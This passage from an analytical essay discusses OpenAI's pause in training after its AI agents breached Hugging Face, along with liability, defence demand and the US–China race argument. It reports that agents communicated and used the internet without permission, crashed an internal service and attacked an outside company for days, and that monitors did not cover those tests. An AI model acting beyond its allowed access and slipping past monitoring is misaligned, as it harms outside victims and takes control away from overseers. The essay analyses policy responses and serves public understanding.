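In these circumstances, the offset condition can explain both why OpenAI paused and why it resumed. Suppose a month of poorly protected training was worth $1 billion to the company and raised the chance of a second breach by ten percentage points. Waiting would then be worthwhile if a breach would cost OpenAI more than $10 billion. If better security cut the added risk to one percentage point, waiting longer would be worthwhile only if a breach would cost more than $100 billion. OpenAI could end the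 pause even though Astra was more capable than earlier models, because it believed it had made training safer.

Some observers suspected that OpenAI's disclosure was a publicity stunt. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins says in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it "was very obviously a PR announcement first." Platformer, whose columnist has a fiancé at Anthropic, calls the theory ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models and let them attack another company for days. Publicity may explain why OpenAI (2026) described the breach as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", but it is a poor explanation for holding back a large training run for weeks.

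Fear of liability is harder to rule out as a motive. OpenAI announced its stricter controls on 21 July, before the letters from Congress and the states, Alabama's subpoena and the lawsuit, but its lawyers could easily have expected these. Any company would shut down and repair systems that an intruder had entered, so OpenAI's response in the first few days doesn't show that it was worried about its models as well as its security. The longer pause in training is better evidence that it was.

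The best available comparison is OpenAI's behaviour before the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw an agent communicating and using the internet without permission. In early July, agents overloaded and crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its tests. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not realise what the agents had been doing, and OpenAI's monitors at the time did not cover those tests. The company concluded that the expanded monitoring system it introduced after the breach would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

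Similar behaviour led to repairs in early July and to a long pause a few weeks later. OpenAI's leaders may have acted because they now understood the danger, or because there was now an outside victim and the public knew about it. Both changes happened within a few days, so it is impossible to tell from this case which one mattered more. Astra's test results added another reason for caution less than three weeks later, and OpenAI cites both the breach and Astra to explain the slowdown.

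Anthropic and Meta would be natural comparisons because their models had also entered outside systems. But Digital Spirits notes that Anthropic's incidents appeared less serious, so even a much weaker response from Anthropic would prove little.

One case can still change an estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that companies generally slow down when they see serious danger. This person expects a pause like OpenAI's to follow such a breach 90% of the time if that is true, and 45% of the time if it is false, because lawyers or investors might demand a pause anyway. OpenAI's pause should then raise this person's estimate to 67%.

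That estimate would apply to companies in a similar position, which can reduce a danger to themselves with a few weeks of work. OpenAI was not obviously at risk of losing the race for good during those weeks. The estimate doesn't cover what OpenAI would do if a rival were close to a decisive strategic advantage, or if making a model safe took two years.

### More AI as the answer

The breach also made AI look more useful. OpenAI responded partly by offering Hugging Face its models for defence, and it expects that AI will soon do most security work, including defending against other AI. Platformer reports that the chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open AI tools for defence. Its members were frustrated that Hugging Face had been unable to use American frontier models against the intruders, because of safeguards the Trump administration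 required, and had turned to Chinese ones.

Buying more AI for defence may be sensible, but it increases demand for the same capabilities that caused the alarm. OpenAI's largest delay was over by the end of August, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and a new Mythos in November. Anthropic has also made spending commitments of almost $900 billion on the assumption that customers will want much more AI.

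### The argument that China would not pause

Several senators at the September hearing accepted that AI agents were dangerous but worried about losing to China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, wanted stronger safeguards but no halt to development, saying, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

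If Ernst is right about China, holding back alone may be the worst choice for the United States in either of the basic games. But the argument depends on the length of the pause. If the American lead is several months, a pause of a few weeks would use up only part of it. The argument also applies less to liability rules or better monitoring, which may slow companies only slightly.

Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, questioned the assumption about China, asking why a country that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents run loose in its tightly controlled economy and society. This is a good reason to expect Beijing to regulate how people use AI agents, but a weaker reason to expect it to slow the development of stronger models, since a government can tightly control a powerful system and still want it before its rivals have it. Neither side offered much evidence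 about China's plans, though their disagreement matters a great deal in a coordination game.

The Chinese government's best-documented statement on AI in the weeks after the breach was about trade. Bessent said in July that the United States would consider sanctions over accusations that Chinese companies trained their models on the outputs of American ones. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that this had no factual or legal basis and threatened to take "all necessary measures". At about the same time, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its model Kimi K3, so anyone can run a copy that the company cannot recall.

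In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve agents, and listed preventing misuse among its aims, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would exempt technology that is already public and make open-source exports easier to license. Like the American order in June, it would limit who can obtain certain AI systems without limiting how quickly domestic companies can build better ones.
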